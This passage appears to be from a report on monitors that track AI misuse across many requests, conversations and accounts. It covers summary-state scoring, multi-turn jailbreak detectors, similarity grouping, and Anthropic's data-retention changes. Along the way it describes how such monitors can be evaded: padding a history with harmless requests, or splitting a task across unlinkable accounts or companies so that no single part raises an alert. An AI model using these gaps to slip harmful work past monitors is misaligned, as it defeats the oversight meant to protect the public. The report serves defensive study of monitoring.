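The team then tried two ways to judge a user's requests together. One used a window of the most recent requests, fewer than 100. This worked when many requests in the window were harmful, but ordinary requests pushed earlier suspicious ones out. The other kept a summary state of the 30 requests with the highest individual scores, from histories of 10 to 400 requests. A language model read these together and judged the user. This second method raised the area under the curve from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. It required little storage and one extra model call per new request.

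Keeping the highest scores may make heavy users look worse simply because they send more requests, much as long robot runs accumulate higher totals. If one harmless request in 100 looks suspicious, a user with 400 requests will have about four suspicious-looking ones in the summary, while a user with ten will probably have none. In the experiments, adding harmless requests to harmful users' histories still made it much harder to catch those users without also flagging harmless users.

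Other monitors summarise the conversation itself. *DeepContext* (2026) converts each turn into a list of numbers that updates a recurrent network's state, taking under 20 milliseconds. Its F1 score was 0.84 on attacks that unfold over several turns. The monitor in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) also compresses each turn, but it can return to the detailed text when necessary. On a different test of 14,038 conversations, its F1 score was 0.94, which was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, with half the false positive rate. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) found the same problem with pictures, where judging one prompt or image was not enough when only the story as a whole was hateful.

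### One purpose, several accounts

A monitor that groups requests by conversation or user cannot detect a purpose spread over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the monitor instead groups requests by similarity, whoever sent them:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the new request together with its own conversation.
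2. The system converts this text into an embedding and finds the most similar existing groups.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the group's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the entries together and decides whether to block the request.

Comparing a request with a summary of each group takes much less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests because the system rarely needed the final step.

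The team mixed simulated cyberattacks with harmless conversations and used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge in both monitors. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouped monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47% of conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouped monitor caught 81% to 87% and the ordinary one caught 75%, at similar false positive rates.

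Harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than one in 100 on a public service, so the advantage there may be smaller. The false positive rate is also high for everyday use, since about 14,700 of every million harmless conversations would include a mistaken refusal.

Similarity between requests is only indirect evidence that they belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that it is impossible to tell from requests alone whether the answers reach one person or several, and note that stronger identity checks would reduce users' access and privacy.

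### Thirty days of stored conversations

Linking conversations requires keeping them, or at least summaries of them. Many business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or replies. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping the text for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as after an automated alert. The system logs every access.

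Keeping a history can also help detect stolen passwords and access keys, because a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time and stand out only against the customer's usual activity. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not argued that detection needs exactly 30 days. Customers in regulated industries accepted the case for monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding the data, because they would have had to notify their own clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on confidential material.

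A monitor can also keep its scores longer than the text it scored. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Scores reveal much less about the user than the text does, but they can't be used later to tell whether two conversations were part of the same plan.

In November 2026, Anthropic began letting businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys, though the 30-day requirement remains. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for about 15 minutes. If the scan raises an alert, the customer receives the details, while Anthropic receives an alert but cannot access the conversations behind it. If someone spread a task over accounts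 at several companies, Anthropic's staff could therefore compare only the separate alerts, and a company's share of the task would trigger one only if it looked suspicious enough.
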